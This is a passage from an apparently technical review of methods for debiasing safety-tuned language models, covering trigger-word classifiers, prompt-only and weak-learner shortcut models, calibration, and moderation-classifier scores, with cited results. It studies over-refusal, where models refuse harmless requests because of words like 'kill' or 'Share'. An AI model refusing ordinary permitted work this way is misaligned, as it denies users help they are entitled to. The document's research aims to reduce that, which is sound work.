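The simplest shortcut-only model predicts the harm label using only the listed trigger words that appear in the request. It has one weight per trigger word, so fitting it takes little time and no special hardware. The procedure has four steps.

1. Turn each training prompt into a row of numbers, one for each listed word. The number can be 1 or 0 for whether the word occurs, or a count of how often it does.
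2. Split the prompts into five parts, called folds. Fit a classifier on four of them, predict the harm label for the fifth, and rotate until every prompt has a prediction from a classifier that never trained on it.
3. Calibrate the predictions, so that about 90% of the prompts with a predicted probability of 0.9 really are harmful.
4. Store b(refuse) and b(answer) for every prompt and leave them unchanged while the main model trains.

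The usual classifiers are logistic regression, which outputs a probability, and a support-vector classifier, which outputs a distance from a dividing line. Logistic regression is easier to work with because the debiasing formulas all need probabilities, and the distance would have to be converted into one first. Features that record only whether each word is present suit short requests. Word counts can give a long prompt an extreme score just because it repeats a word.

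The folds matter most for rare words. If a listed word occurs in only one prompt, and that prompt is harmless, a classifier trained on it can memorise its label and predict it almost perfectly. A classifier trained without that prompt has no data on the word and relies on the rest of the list. Clark and colleagues trained both of their models on the same data. They mention the risk of overfitting but consider most shortcut-only models too simple for it to matter. That view is reasonable for a list of a few dozen common words but less so for a list of thousands.

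### One training step

In the running example, the word-only classifier gives refusal a probability of 0.9375 if the trigger word is present and 0.15 if it is absent. Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each class a probability of 0.5. The combined prediction in a product of experts then equals the word-only classifier's prediction. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the combined probability for the correct label.

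| Training prompt | Ordinary loss | Product of experts | Product with the class prior divided out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word present, harmful | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Word present, harmless | 0.69 | 2.77 | 4.11 |
| Word absent, harmful | 0.69 | 1.90 | 0.88 |
| Word absent, harmless | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Under the trigger-word classifier, a harmless prompt containing the trigger word has about 43 times the loss of a harmful one. The gradients from the 600 harmful prompts and the 40 harmless ones still cancel out, so the main model has to use something else in the requests to separate them.

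The last column divides out the class prior. For a prompt with the word, the classifier's odds of refusal are 15 to 1, and dividing by the corpus odds of 1 to 4 gives 60 to 1. The two groups no longer balance when the main model is undecided, because the 600 harmful prompts push towards refusing with a total of 9.8 and the 40 harmless ones push towards answering with 39.3. They balance when the main model's probability of refusing drops to 0.2, which is the share of harmful prompts in the corpus. Prompts without the word balance at the same point, so the word doesn't change the main model's probability of refusing, and that probability matches the base rate.

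Many libraries can give the rarer class extra weight when fitting a classifier. Giving both classes equal total weight already corrects for the prior. The word-only classifier then outputs odds of 60 to 1, because the word occurs in 30% of harmful prompts and 0.5% of harmless ones. A developer who also divides out the prior gets 240 to 1, and the main model ends up refusing too little.

### Why calibration matters

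A classifier can pick the right label with too much or too little confidence, and the main model compensates for the error. If the main model could use only the trigger word, its predictions for prompts containing that word would converge to the values in the next table, which have the prior divided out.

| Classifier's probability of refusal | Main model's probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (too low) | 48% |
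| 0.9375 (correct) | 20% |
| 0.99 (too high) | 4% |

For a safety-tuned model, an overconfident classifier is more dangerous than an underconfident one, because it reverses the shortcut and the main model then treats "kill" as a sign that a request is harmless. An underconfident classifier leaves part of the shortcut in place.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. Once the shortcut-only model's calibration error passes a certain threshold, further increases make the main model agree less often with the label that the valid features alone would support. The proof assumes two equally common classes and the same conditional independence as the product of experts, so it does not directly apply to a corpus where a fifth of the prompts are harmful.

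A second result in the paper, about accuracy on ordinary data, means that with two classes and no division by the prior, the main model will refuse a request containing the trigger word only if the full request makes harm more likely than the word alone does. The probability of harm must exceed 93.75% if the classifier is correct, but 99% if it is overconfident, so an overconfident classifier makes the main model answer more requests that it should refuse.

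The two remedies tested were temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which changes how confident the classifier is but not which label it predicts. Dirichlet calibration fits a linear transformation of the log probabilities, so it can also correct a bias towards one class. The tests used FEVER, a fact-checking task in which some words in a claim reveal the label, and the word-overlap shortcut that HANS measures. The figures are accuracy on test data where the shortcut fails, averaged over five runs.

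| | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, FEVER | 62.0% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Product of experts, HANS | 68.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Learned-mixin, FEVER | 59.8% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Learned-mixin, HANS | 65.5% | 63.2% | 62.7% |

Ordinary training reached 56.5% on FEVER and 61.2% on HANS. Dirichlet calibration's gain on FEVER was well above the variation between runs, but its gain on HANS was smaller than the variation between single runs of the uncalibrated product. The learned-mixin got worse on HANS with calibration. Xiong and colleagues note that their theory does not cover the learned-mixin, because its trust factor g(x) changes what the best shortcut-only model would be. Multiplying log b by g(x) is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each example, so the learned-mixin already makes a similar adjustment. In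 image classification, calibration helped inconsistently.

A developer should compare the predicted and actual share of harmful prompts separately for each common trigger word, because opposite errors on two words can cancel out in an average calibration error. Sampling error limits the precision of this comparison. Even with 640 prompts, the true odds for the word in the running example could plausibly lie anywhere between 11 to 1 and 22 to 1. The odds for a word with 20 prompts can hardly be estimated, so it is safer to merge such words into one feature or drop them.

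### A refusal is a sequence of tokens

Everything so far treats refusal as one of two classes. A language model instead produces a response token by token, and its fine-tuning loss is a sum over all of them:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The word-only classifier outputs two numbers for the whole prompt, and there is no settled way to include them in this sum. They could be used to weight the loss of the entire response, change the prediction at the first response token, or adjust a separate decision about whether to refuse or answer.

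Weighting is the easiest to implement because the developer only has to multiply the whole sum by 1 − b(y), which works in any training code that accepts example weights. But the weight also affects tokens that have nothing to do with refusing. In the running example, each of the 7,960 harmless prompts without the word gets a weight of 0.15, so the model learns less from most of its ordinary answers.

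Response length can also undo the correction. Some training code divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. If refusals have 20 tokens and answers have 200, the opening of a refusal then counts ten times as much as the opening of an answer. Harmful and harmless prompts containing the trigger word should carry equal weight, but the loss would favour refusing by ten to one in the opening tokens, where the response becomes a refusal or an answer.

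Liu and colleagues use GRPO, among other methods, for DeShortcut-Align. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and rescales their rewards by the group's average and spread. This rescaling would cancel the effect of multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by 0.06, so a developer has to apply the weight to that prompt's term in the loss instead. A correction that starts late may also have little effect. In a reinforcement learning run that Liu and colleagues traced, false refusals were still rising between steps 40 and 100, when the reward was already close to its maximum, and the training signal faded after that.

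Developers can combine predictions at the first token only and train on the rest of the response with the ordinary loss. They sort possible opening tokens into those that begin a refusal and those that begin an answer, then multiply each token's probability by b(refuse) or b(answer) accordingly. Clark and colleagues did something similar for question answering, where the model marks the first and last tokens of the answer in a text. They built a separate shortcut-only model for each position.

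Sorting is the weak point when the method is applied to refusals. Both "I can't help with that" and "I'd suggest a different command" can begin with "I". If two responses differ only from the second or third token, the trigger word can still influence which one the model produces. A reasoning model starts with its reasoning instead of a fixed refusal phrase. The method therefore suits data in which every refusal begins with the same wording. Kim and Kim traced false refusals to this kind of data, but a developer who follows their advice and trains on explanations alone loses the fixed opening that the method requires.

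A shortcut-only model that scored every token would avoid the sorting. *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation* (2024) describes a second language model, trained on hate speech and other offensive text, that gives a probability to every possible next token and so exposes the toxic candidates. A word-only classifier can't do this, and a language model trained to refuse whenever a trigger word occurs would be much larger and harder to calibrate than the classifier.

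The refuse-or-answer decision can also be made in an explicit step, for example by a small classifier, or head, that reads the language model's internal state. Training this head without the shortcut does not by itself change the model's text, and the head may also rely on trigger words. *The Illusion of Intent* tested simple linear classifiers of this type for detecting harmful prompts. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one, fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when telltale words were removed. Guessing would give 0.5, so the ranking had largely reversed.

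In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead made the refusal decision part of the response. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on responses that begin with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The model learns to produce the token first and then text that fits it. At test time, the probability of the refusal token serves as a score, and the developer can set the threshold above which the model refuses.

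This is the closest match to the two-class formulas. A product of experts would multiply the probabilities of the two markers by b(refuse) and b(answer) during training and leave the rest of the response unchanged. Adjusting the threshold is another way to correct the base rate. In the running example, moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 would undo the fourfold error caused by leaving the prior in.

Jain and colleagues did not use a shortcut-only model, so the combination remains untested, but their results suggest that the marker works. They trained on about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble the refused requests but deserve an answer. When the contrast examples were included, training with the marker gave a better trade-off between correct and false refusals than training without it. Safety was only one of five reasons for refusing in this data; others included incomplete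 questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The researchers also warn that the text does not always follow the marker.

### The trial on toxic language

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested the full procedure on a related task, detecting toxic language. It used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic, and a hand-made word list in three categories: neutral names for minorities ("gay", "Muslim"), slurs and other possibly offensive names for them, and swear words. A support-vector classifier took the counts of these words as input, and the main model, RoBERTa-large, was trained with the learned-mixin and its entropy penalty. The result dates from a time when a classifier with a few hundred million parameters was state of the art.

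Two of the word-only models failed before debiasing began. The model that used only neutral identity terms reached 63% accuracy, and the one that used only slurs reached 67%. Since 63% of the tweets were harmless, the first model did no better than if it had labeled every tweet harmless. Each type of word appeared in only about 4% of the training tweets, so these models had no information about most tweets. Zhou and colleagues continued with the swear words alone and with the full list.

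| | No debiasing | Swear words | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test tweets | 94.2% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| False positives, tweets with swear words | 64.7% | 43.7% | 44.6% |
| False positives, tweets with slurs | 85.7% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| False positives, tweets with neutral identity terms | 10.2% | 14.0% | 11.2% |

A false positive is a harmless tweet that the model calls toxic, the counterpart of a false refusal. The 21-point drop for swear words is large but comes from few tweets. The F1 score for this group implies that it contained at most about 250 harmless tweets, so debiasing removed around 50 false positives. Over the whole test set of 12,893 tweets, debiasing added nearly 590 errors. Most of these seem to be toxic tweets with swear words that the model now missed, because swear words do help identify toxic tweets. The change for slurs is even weaker evidence, because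 the reported rates fit a group of only 14 harmless tweets, where 14 points would be two tweets.

False positives on neutral identity terms rose after debiasing against swear words, which suggests that the main model relied more on words that its shortcut-only model did not cover.

The training seems to have worked as intended. When Zhou and colleagues added the word-only model back at test time, accuracy returned to about 94.2%, so the main model had learned to rely on the word-only model for the trigger words. Both debiased models also did better than the original on a set of 3,000 sentences whose toxic examples contain almost no swear words, though no model did well on that set.

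Results were worse on a second dataset, whose creators had collected tweets by searching for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. False positives rose from 63.6% to 72.7% for swear words and from 25.0% to 28.6% for neutral identity terms. Each increase could reflect a single tweet (8 out of 11 instead of 7, for example), so the results are better evidence of no improvement than of real harm. Still, the way the tweets were collected is a plausible cause. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) explain in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that no more than 3% of tweets are toxic, so dataset creators search for known terms to find enough of them. In this dataset, 83% of the tweets were toxic, which leaves few harmless uses of the listed words to learn from. A safety corpus built by searching for dangerous words would also contain few harmless uses of those words.

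Zhou and colleagues also studied African American English, which toxicity classifiers flag too often. A shortcut-only model based on the estimated dialect lowered false positives on such tweets only from 16.8% to 16.1%. Correcting labels lowered them to 12.7%, while the overall F1 score dropped by less than a point. For this, the team had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled tweets in standard English and changed the label if a classifier found the rewritten version harmless. This changed the labels of 954 tweets, 12% of the toxic ones in that dialect. They agreed with 84% of the new labels in a sample of 50, and they advise against using the method in practice. It would not transfer directly to trigger words, since replacing "kill" can change a request's meaning. The comparison still suggests checking the labels of harmless-looking prompts with trigger words before training anything on them.

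### Later trials

Two later methods for toxic language use the same word list. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) trains a classifier to make the same prediction whether or not it is given the presence of a listed word as input. In the reported results, this produced fewer false positives than ordinary training for all three categories, and usually fewer than the learned-mixin, with little loss of accuracy. Deleting the listed words before training and testing worked less well and made false positives on neutral identity terms more common, probably because no list is complete and the remaining words carry the same associations.

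Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, try to keep the useful part of a word's influence. In their data, one common swear word occurred in 878 toxic and 46 harmless tweets, close to the ratio in the running example. They train three classifiers together: one on the whole sentence, one on the listed words alone, and one on the words combined with their context. At test time, they subtract the score the system would give if it had only the listed words, which preserves what a word contributes through its context. This correction is narrower than the shuffled-prompt correction of Tasawong and colleagues, which also subtracts evidence from unlisted words. Lu and colleagues report better accuracy and fewer false positives than competing methods, including the learned-mixin. Unlike a product of experts, their method still needs the word classifier after training.

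As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have trained a word-only classifier on refusals and used it to debias a language model. The closest work on refusal, by Liu and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues, changes the training data instead. A small first trial could use a few hundred trigger words, a marker for refusing or answering, and a product of experts with the class prior divided out. The test would have to include contrast pairs, because a model that had merely learned to ignore "kill" would also do well if tested only on harmless prompts.

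## Prompt-only models and other restricted views of a request

A trigger-word classifier covers only the words on its list. Another way to build a shortcut-only model is to hide part of the input, which doesn't require anyone to list the words. If a model predicts the label well without information that the task requires, it must be using a shortcut. The idea comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

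### Hypothesis-only models

A hypothesis-only model does much better than chance, even though it never receives the premise, because of how researchers collected the data. Annotators received a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit, and they tended to use the same words for the same label. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that in SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, 99.7% of the hypotheses with "Nobody" are contradictions and 91.0% of those with "vacation" are neutral. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI, while a simple text classifier that read only the hypotheses reached 67.2%. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, the figures were 35.4% and 53.7%.

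Models that read both sentences learn these patterns too. BERT, trained on SNLI, correctly labeled 98.2% of test examples when every pattern pointed to the correct label, but only 71.2% when every pattern pointed to a wrong one. The debiasing methods use the hypothesis-only model's probabilities as b, and the main model then has to learn from the relation between the sentences.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used this method to train a 14-million-parameter model on all 549,367 SNLI training examples. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. On 150 test examples with a negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a gain of about six examples.

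This is weak evidence for a product of experts, partly because the method is really a form of reweighting. Each example gets the weight

1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

where confidence is the probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to its preferred label, right or wrong, and ε is a small constant. The weight therefore ignores whether the shortcut worked. In the running example, all 640 prompts with the trigger word would get the same weight, about 1.10, and harmful prompts would still outnumber harmless ones by 15 to 1. The reweighting of Clark and colleagues avoids this because it uses the probability of the correct label.

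The paper also reports two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. If the higher figure were right, this model and the debiased one would both be correct on at least 46.8% of the test set, yet they reportedly agree on only 45.0%. The lower figure is therefore more plausible. But it is far below the 67.2% in *HypoNLI*, so the hypothesis-only model probably missed much of the shortcut.

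Earlier results with a true product are mixed. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) lists figures from Mahabadi and colleagues. On a version of the fact-checking task FEVER in which the claims alone don't predict the label, the product raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%. On the MultiNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, it reached 76.8%, no better than an ordinary BERT model at 77.0%.

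### Why a prompt-only model learns the task itself

Natural language inference requires both a premise and a hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only model lacks part of the input it needs. A single-turn request has no second part to hide. A prompt-only model is therefore an ordinary harm classifier rather than the equivalent of a hypothesis-only model, because the harm label depends on the prompt and the model has all the information it needs to predict that label properly.

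The effect on a product of experts follows from its formula. Suppose the prompt-only model is perfect, so that b(c) = P(c | x) for every request x. Training pushes the combined prediction towards P(c | x) as well:

softmax(log p + log b) = P(c | x)

This holds only if p gives every class the same probability. The prompt-only model has learned the task and left the main model nothing to learn, so the ideal main model assigns "refuse" a probability of 50% for every request. With the class prior divided out, that probability is 20% for every request in the running example, so the main model answers everything, including the 2,000 harmful prompts.

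Reweighting fails in the same way, for example when some labels are wrong. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 labels in the running example are wrong, and the prompt-only model always gives the correct label a probability of 0.98. The 9,800 correctly labelled prompts get a weight of 0.02 each, and the 200 mislabelled ones get 0.98 each. Both groups then have a total weight of 196, so half of the training signal comes from mislabelled prompts.

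Sanh and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the size of their shortcut-only model. Their main model was BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. When the shortcut-only model had 41.4 million, the main model's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples fell to 28%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. On HANS, which tests the word-overlap shortcut, the main model was right on 97% of the examples where the shortcut fails and 3% of those where the shortcut works. It had learned to do the opposite of the shortcut-only model. A refusal model with this fault would answer bomb-making questions and refuse questions about Python.

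### Predicting refusals from the question alone

A prompt-only model can also predict the refusal label. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, labelled its responses to 1,706 prompts by hand and trained a classifier that recognised refusals with 96.5% accuracy. They used this classifier to label ChatGPT's responses to 10,000 questions from the website Quora, then trained other classifiers to predict refusal from the question alone. On 985 questions with hand-labelled responses, a BERT model was right 75.9% of the time, and logistic regression on words and phrases of up to three words was right 73.9% of the time.

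ChatGPT answered 93% of the questions that Quora had marked as sincere and 53% of the insincere ones. With the test sample's mix of the two, a model that always predicted an answer from ChatGPT would have been right about 69% of the time. Using the question's text raised the BERT model's accuracy only about 7 points above that. BERT classified about 20 more questions correctly than logistic regression did, a difference small enough to be partly chance.

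The phrases that best predicted refusal included "trump", "girls", "men", "indians", "muslims" and "stupid", while "what are" predicted an answer. Reuter and Schulze say they cannot tell whether ChatGPT avoided controversial people or whether such people attract questions that deserve a refusal. They also defined refusal broadly, and only 346 of the 646 responses they counted as refusals were plain rejections. The rest included 215 answers to a related but more acceptable question and 61 that contradicted an assumption in the question.

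The study is mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT has changed many times since, and the classifier's output cannot serve as b because it predicts the refusal label. The list of phrases is still an easy way to look for candidates, especially if the developer can query the model but cannot see its token probabilities.

In a later version of the idea, the model predicts whether it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a test with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, plus paraphrases. The model first states whether it would refuse and rates its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. It then receives the same request in a fresh conversation. A request that the model rates as harmless but expects to refuse would be a good candidate for human review. Self-prediction has the usual problem as a shortcut-only model, because the model reads the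 complete request and so isn't limited to shortcuts.

### Preference data

A preference dataset contains two responses to each prompt and a record of which one the annotator preferred. Developers use it to train a reward model, which scores responses, or to train the language model directly. Suppose every pair consists of one refusal and one answer. A prompt-only model can predict how likely the annotator is to prefer the refusal without seeing either response. But the content of the responses matters here, because an annotator may prefer a careful answer to a sensitive question over a refusal, but not a reckless one.

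If refusals win most pairs whose prompt contains "kill", a product of experts cancels that advantage, as it does for the trigger word in the running example. The reward model must then learn from the content of the responses, such as whether an answer gives dangerous details.

But the prompt still reveals the user's intent in full. If refusals are nearly always preferred for requests to build a bomb, the prompt-only model predicts that too, and training discounts this justified preference along with the habit of refusing. Some datasets make this worse. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes SPA-VL, a preference dataset of questions about images in which refusals are selected as the better response to unsafe questions. These preferences add little information beyond a harm label, so a prompt-only model is again close to learning the whole task.

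A response-only model, which sees the two responses but not the prompt, is closer to the original method. It could learn that responses with an apology tend to be preferred, and a product of experts would remove this general preference for refusals. The response-only model would learn about intent only from responses that repeat the request, such as "I can't help you build a bomb". Stock refusals are therefore useful because they keep the request hidden, whereas the explanations that Kim and Kim recommend would reveal it.

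### Requests with hidden context

In a longer conversation, the harm label can depend on the system prompt or on earlier turns. "How much of this would be fatal?" is a reasonable question in a tool for hospital pharmacists but alarming after several messages about a hated relative. A model that reads only the last message cannot distinguish the two cases. If 70 of 100 conversations that end with this question are harmful, such a model can do no better than assign refusal a probability of 0.7, regardless of its size. Like a hypothesis-only model, it is limited by missing information, so a last-message-only model is the most faithful adaptation of the method to refusals.

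A last-message model only helps if the context changes the label often enough. In a corpus where nearly every message is clearly harmful or clearly harmless on its own, the last-message model would learn the task and the main model would fail to learn it. To avoid this, a developer could write two contexts for each message, one that makes it harmful and one that makes it harmless, which produces contrast pairs that share a whole message.

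Even with such data, some messages fully reveal the intent on their own. A request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog is harmful after almost any earlier conversation, so the shortcut-only model should not discount it. One solution is to apply the correction only to messages that appear with both labels and to set b to the class frequencies for all others. Once the prior is divided out, the correction has no effect on those other messages, and the main model learns from them as usual.

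For questions about images, a model that sees only the text is in a similar position whenever the harm lies in the picture.

### Opening words

A model given only the first word of a request is one of the safest restricted views, because that word reveals very little about intent. Earlier debiasing work used such models on synthetic data where researchers had put a token that hinted at the label at the start of each hypothesis. Ordinary safety data can contain nearly the same kind of cue by accident.

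Chen and colleagues found an example in VLGuard, a dataset for safety-tuning models that take images and text. More than 80% of its safe questions begin with "What". Only unsafe questions begin with "Share", and all the unsafe questions have refusals as responses. To test whether tuned models rely on this pattern, they reworded harmless questions to begin with "Share" and measured how often the models refused. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, on VLGuard's harmless questions.

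| Training | Refused, original wording | Refused, beginning with "Share" |
|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Safety data mixed into fine-tuning | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Safety tuning as a separate last step | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning, NPO method | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning, RMU method | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The first row shows that the new wording does not make the questions look dangerous to an untuned model, so the tuning must have taught the model to refuse them. A model with 13 billion parameters behaved much the same, with 92.6% and 76.1% for the two kinds of safety tuning. Hiding the word "Share" also lowered the probability of a refusal. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than most of the results on words like "kill", since "Share" has no plausible connection with harm. But it comes from one dataset with an unusually clean split, and a more varied corpus would probably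 produce a weaker effect.

The last two rows show unlearning, a remedy that needs no shortcut-only model. It trains the model to lose its ability to produce harmful content instead of teaching it to refuse, so opening words never occur with a refusal label. NPO pushes the model away from its original behaviour on unsafe data, and RMU turns its internal representation of that data into noise. The refusal rate does not count irrelevant replies to harmless questions, but accuracy on general image questions fell by only about one or two points in most cases.

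No safe question in this data begins with "Share", so an opening-word model's b(refuse) is close to 1 for that word. If that model were used for debiasing, through either reweighting or a product of experts, the unsafe questions that begin with "Share" would have almost no effect on training. The debiased model would no longer learn to refuse because of the word, but it would also miss whatever else it could learn about harm from those questions, and it would never see a harmless use of "Share". Rewording some of the safe questions, as Chen and colleagues did for their test, would supply the missing examples with little work.

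A first-word model suits shortcuts like the one Tasawong and colleagues found in WildGuard's training data, where safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful prompts tend to be instructions. It can't capture a trigger word in the middle of a sentence.

### Shuffled words

A model that receives the words of a request in random order can use every word but not the grammar. It resembles the trigger-word classifier but doesn't need a list. Any classifier that only counts words is restricted in the same way, because it ignores their order.

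In hypothesis-only experiments by Liu and colleagues, a classifier based on single words reached 60.2% accuracy on SNLI and 49.8% on MultiNLI. One based on patterns of up to three words in order reached 64.4% and 52.9%. Single words therefore accounted for most of the improvement over guessing, so a classifier that saw the words in shuffled order would have captured most of the shortcut.

Shuffling the words of a request leaves too much of its intent visible. The words "kill", "Python" and "process" suggest a programming question in any order, so a good shuffled-word model would classify the stock example correctly and leave the main model little to learn from it. Shuffling does hide who does what to whom. "How do I stop my ex from tracking my phone?" and "How do I track my ex from my phone?" use nearly the same words, and only the order shows which one is a request for help with stalking.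 Training against a shuffled-word model would focus the main model on such cases at the expense of the legitimate evidence in the vocabulary. The subtraction experiment with shuffled prompts, which lowered recall, had the same drawback.

### Small and briefly trained models

The remaining approach lets the shortcut-only model read everything but limits its ability to learn. Such a model is called a weak learner. The assumption is that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, so a weak learner will pick them up first.

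Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, build a weak learner by limiting its training, on the assumption that models learn shortcuts early. To check this assumption, they added a digit that usually matched the label to 30% of the MultiNLI examples. Early in training, BERT was right on almost all test examples with a matching digit and wrong on almost all with a misleading one. For real data, they train a copy of the main model on 2,000 examples for three epochs, or on 500 examples for four epochs if the task is easier, and then apply it to the rest of the training data.

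They choose these numbers so that the weak learner is right on 60 to 70% of unseen training examples and gives more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. Across ten runs on MultiNLI, accuracy stayed between 61 and 65%, apart from a rare run that failed to learn anything and was easy to spot.

Sanh and colleagues instead limit the model's size, using a BERT model with about 4 million parameters as the weak learner and training it on the full data. To find out what it had learned, they examined 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always because of a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment in 51%, mostly where the sentences shared many words. Negation and word overlap are the two best-known shortcuts in this data, and the model learned both without the researchers specifying either one.

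Two later papers vary this approach. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) build the weak learner from the main model's shallow layers and train both at once. In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate small yes-or-no classifier for each class, because they found that a multi-class classifier learns shortcuts more slowly. Their comparison includes a two-class task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS tests this task on pairs that share many words.

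| Source of the weak learner | MultiNLI | HANS | Question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 84.5% | 62.4% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| Brief training (Utama and colleagues) | 81.9% | 66.8% | 86.1% | 56.3% |
| Small model (Sanh and colleagues) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 88.0% | 46.4% |
| Shallow layers (Ghaddar and colleagues) | 83.2% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 46.5% |
| One classifier per class (Jeon and colleagues) | 82.7% | 72.6% | 86.8% | 58.1% |

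Every method improved results on the tests where the shortcut fails and lowered accuracy on ordinary data. The last two columns are more relevant here because they cover two-class tasks, and refusing or answering is also a choice between two classes. Jeon and colleagues' method has its smallest lead there, 0.7 points over the best earlier result, because splitting a two-class task into yes-or-no questions changes nothing. A developer working on refusals therefore has little reason to prefer it to the simpler methods.

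The main drawback of a weak learner for refusals is that it can still detect any intent that is easy to recognise. It will classify an openly harmful request confidently and correctly, for the right reasons, and the debiasing formulas will discount that request just as they discount a shortcut. This could reduce accuracy on such requests. On HANS, Sanh and colleagues found that a product of experts raised accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% where the shortcut gives the right answer. For refusals, the examples where the shortcut works are harmful requests with trigger words, and losing 17 points on them would be unacceptable.

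Adding the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product's loss softened both effects. Accuracy was 41.4% where the shortcut fails and 94.5% where it works. Utama and colleagues make a similar compromise by gradually weakening the correction during training. When the correction faded out completely, the main model relied on the shortcut again.

The criteria for choosing a weak learner would also need to change for refusal data. If 80% of the prompts in a corpus are harmless, a model that answers everything is already 80% accurate, so a target of 60 to 70% makes no sense. Requiring high confidence is a bigger problem, because a model that is right two thirds of the time but almost always more than 90% confident is badly overconfident. A developer would have to calibrate it before using it in a product of experts. The developer could also use the weak learner's errors to define groups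 for worst-group training, which does not use the probabilities directly.

Contrast pairs are a better test of a weak learner than overall accuracy. A learner that relies on the trigger word gives both requests in a pair roughly the same probability of harm. If it regularly scores the harmful one higher, it has started to learn the task, and the developer should make it smaller or stop its training earlier.

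## Using moderation classifier scores

A developer has to build each of the restricted models above, but moderation classifiers already exist and many are free to download. Their scores are a poor choice for b, and using them to sort prompts into groups is risky.

### What the classifiers output

Most current moderation classifiers are language models fine-tuned to write a short verdict. Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) labels a prompt safe, controversial or unsafe and names one of nine categories, such as violence or self-harm. "Controversial" covers requests whose harm depends on context or policy. These requests count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

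Turning a verdict into a probability takes one more step. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the raw scores z that the model gives to its possible label words and rescale them:

P(harmful) = exp(z_harmful) / (exp(z_harmful) + exp(z_safe))

One study tested nine open classifiers and found that most were overconfident. WildGuard had the best calibration of the six that classify prompts, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 14.4 points on average. The study left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't easily be read as probabilities.

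### The data behind them

WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, most of them synthetic. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, following the ten types in XSTest. Even so, harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones by almost three to one among the synthetic prompts without jailbreak tactics. Another 1,888 prompts come from real chats and have labels from OpenAI's moderation service, so WildGuard can reproduce that service's errors.

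The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million samples. For each harm category, they chose keywords, such as "bomb" and "TNT" for explosives, and had a language model write prompts around them. To prevent shortcuts, they also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair shows that "make" can be harmless, but it includes no harmless use of "bomb", so it doesn't discourage the classifier from treating that word as a sign of harm, which is the shortcut that matters for work on false refusals.

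*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes data closer to contrast pairs. The 1.26 million records cover 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The smaller of the report's two models wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. These are the company's own averages over seven benchmarks, which do not include XSTest or OR-Bench.

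### The score as a shortcut-only model

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of the harmful prompts in the running example and 5% of the harmless ones, or 1,900 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. After calibration, b(refuse) is 1,900/2,300, or 0.83, for flagged prompts and 100/7,700, or 0.013, for the others.

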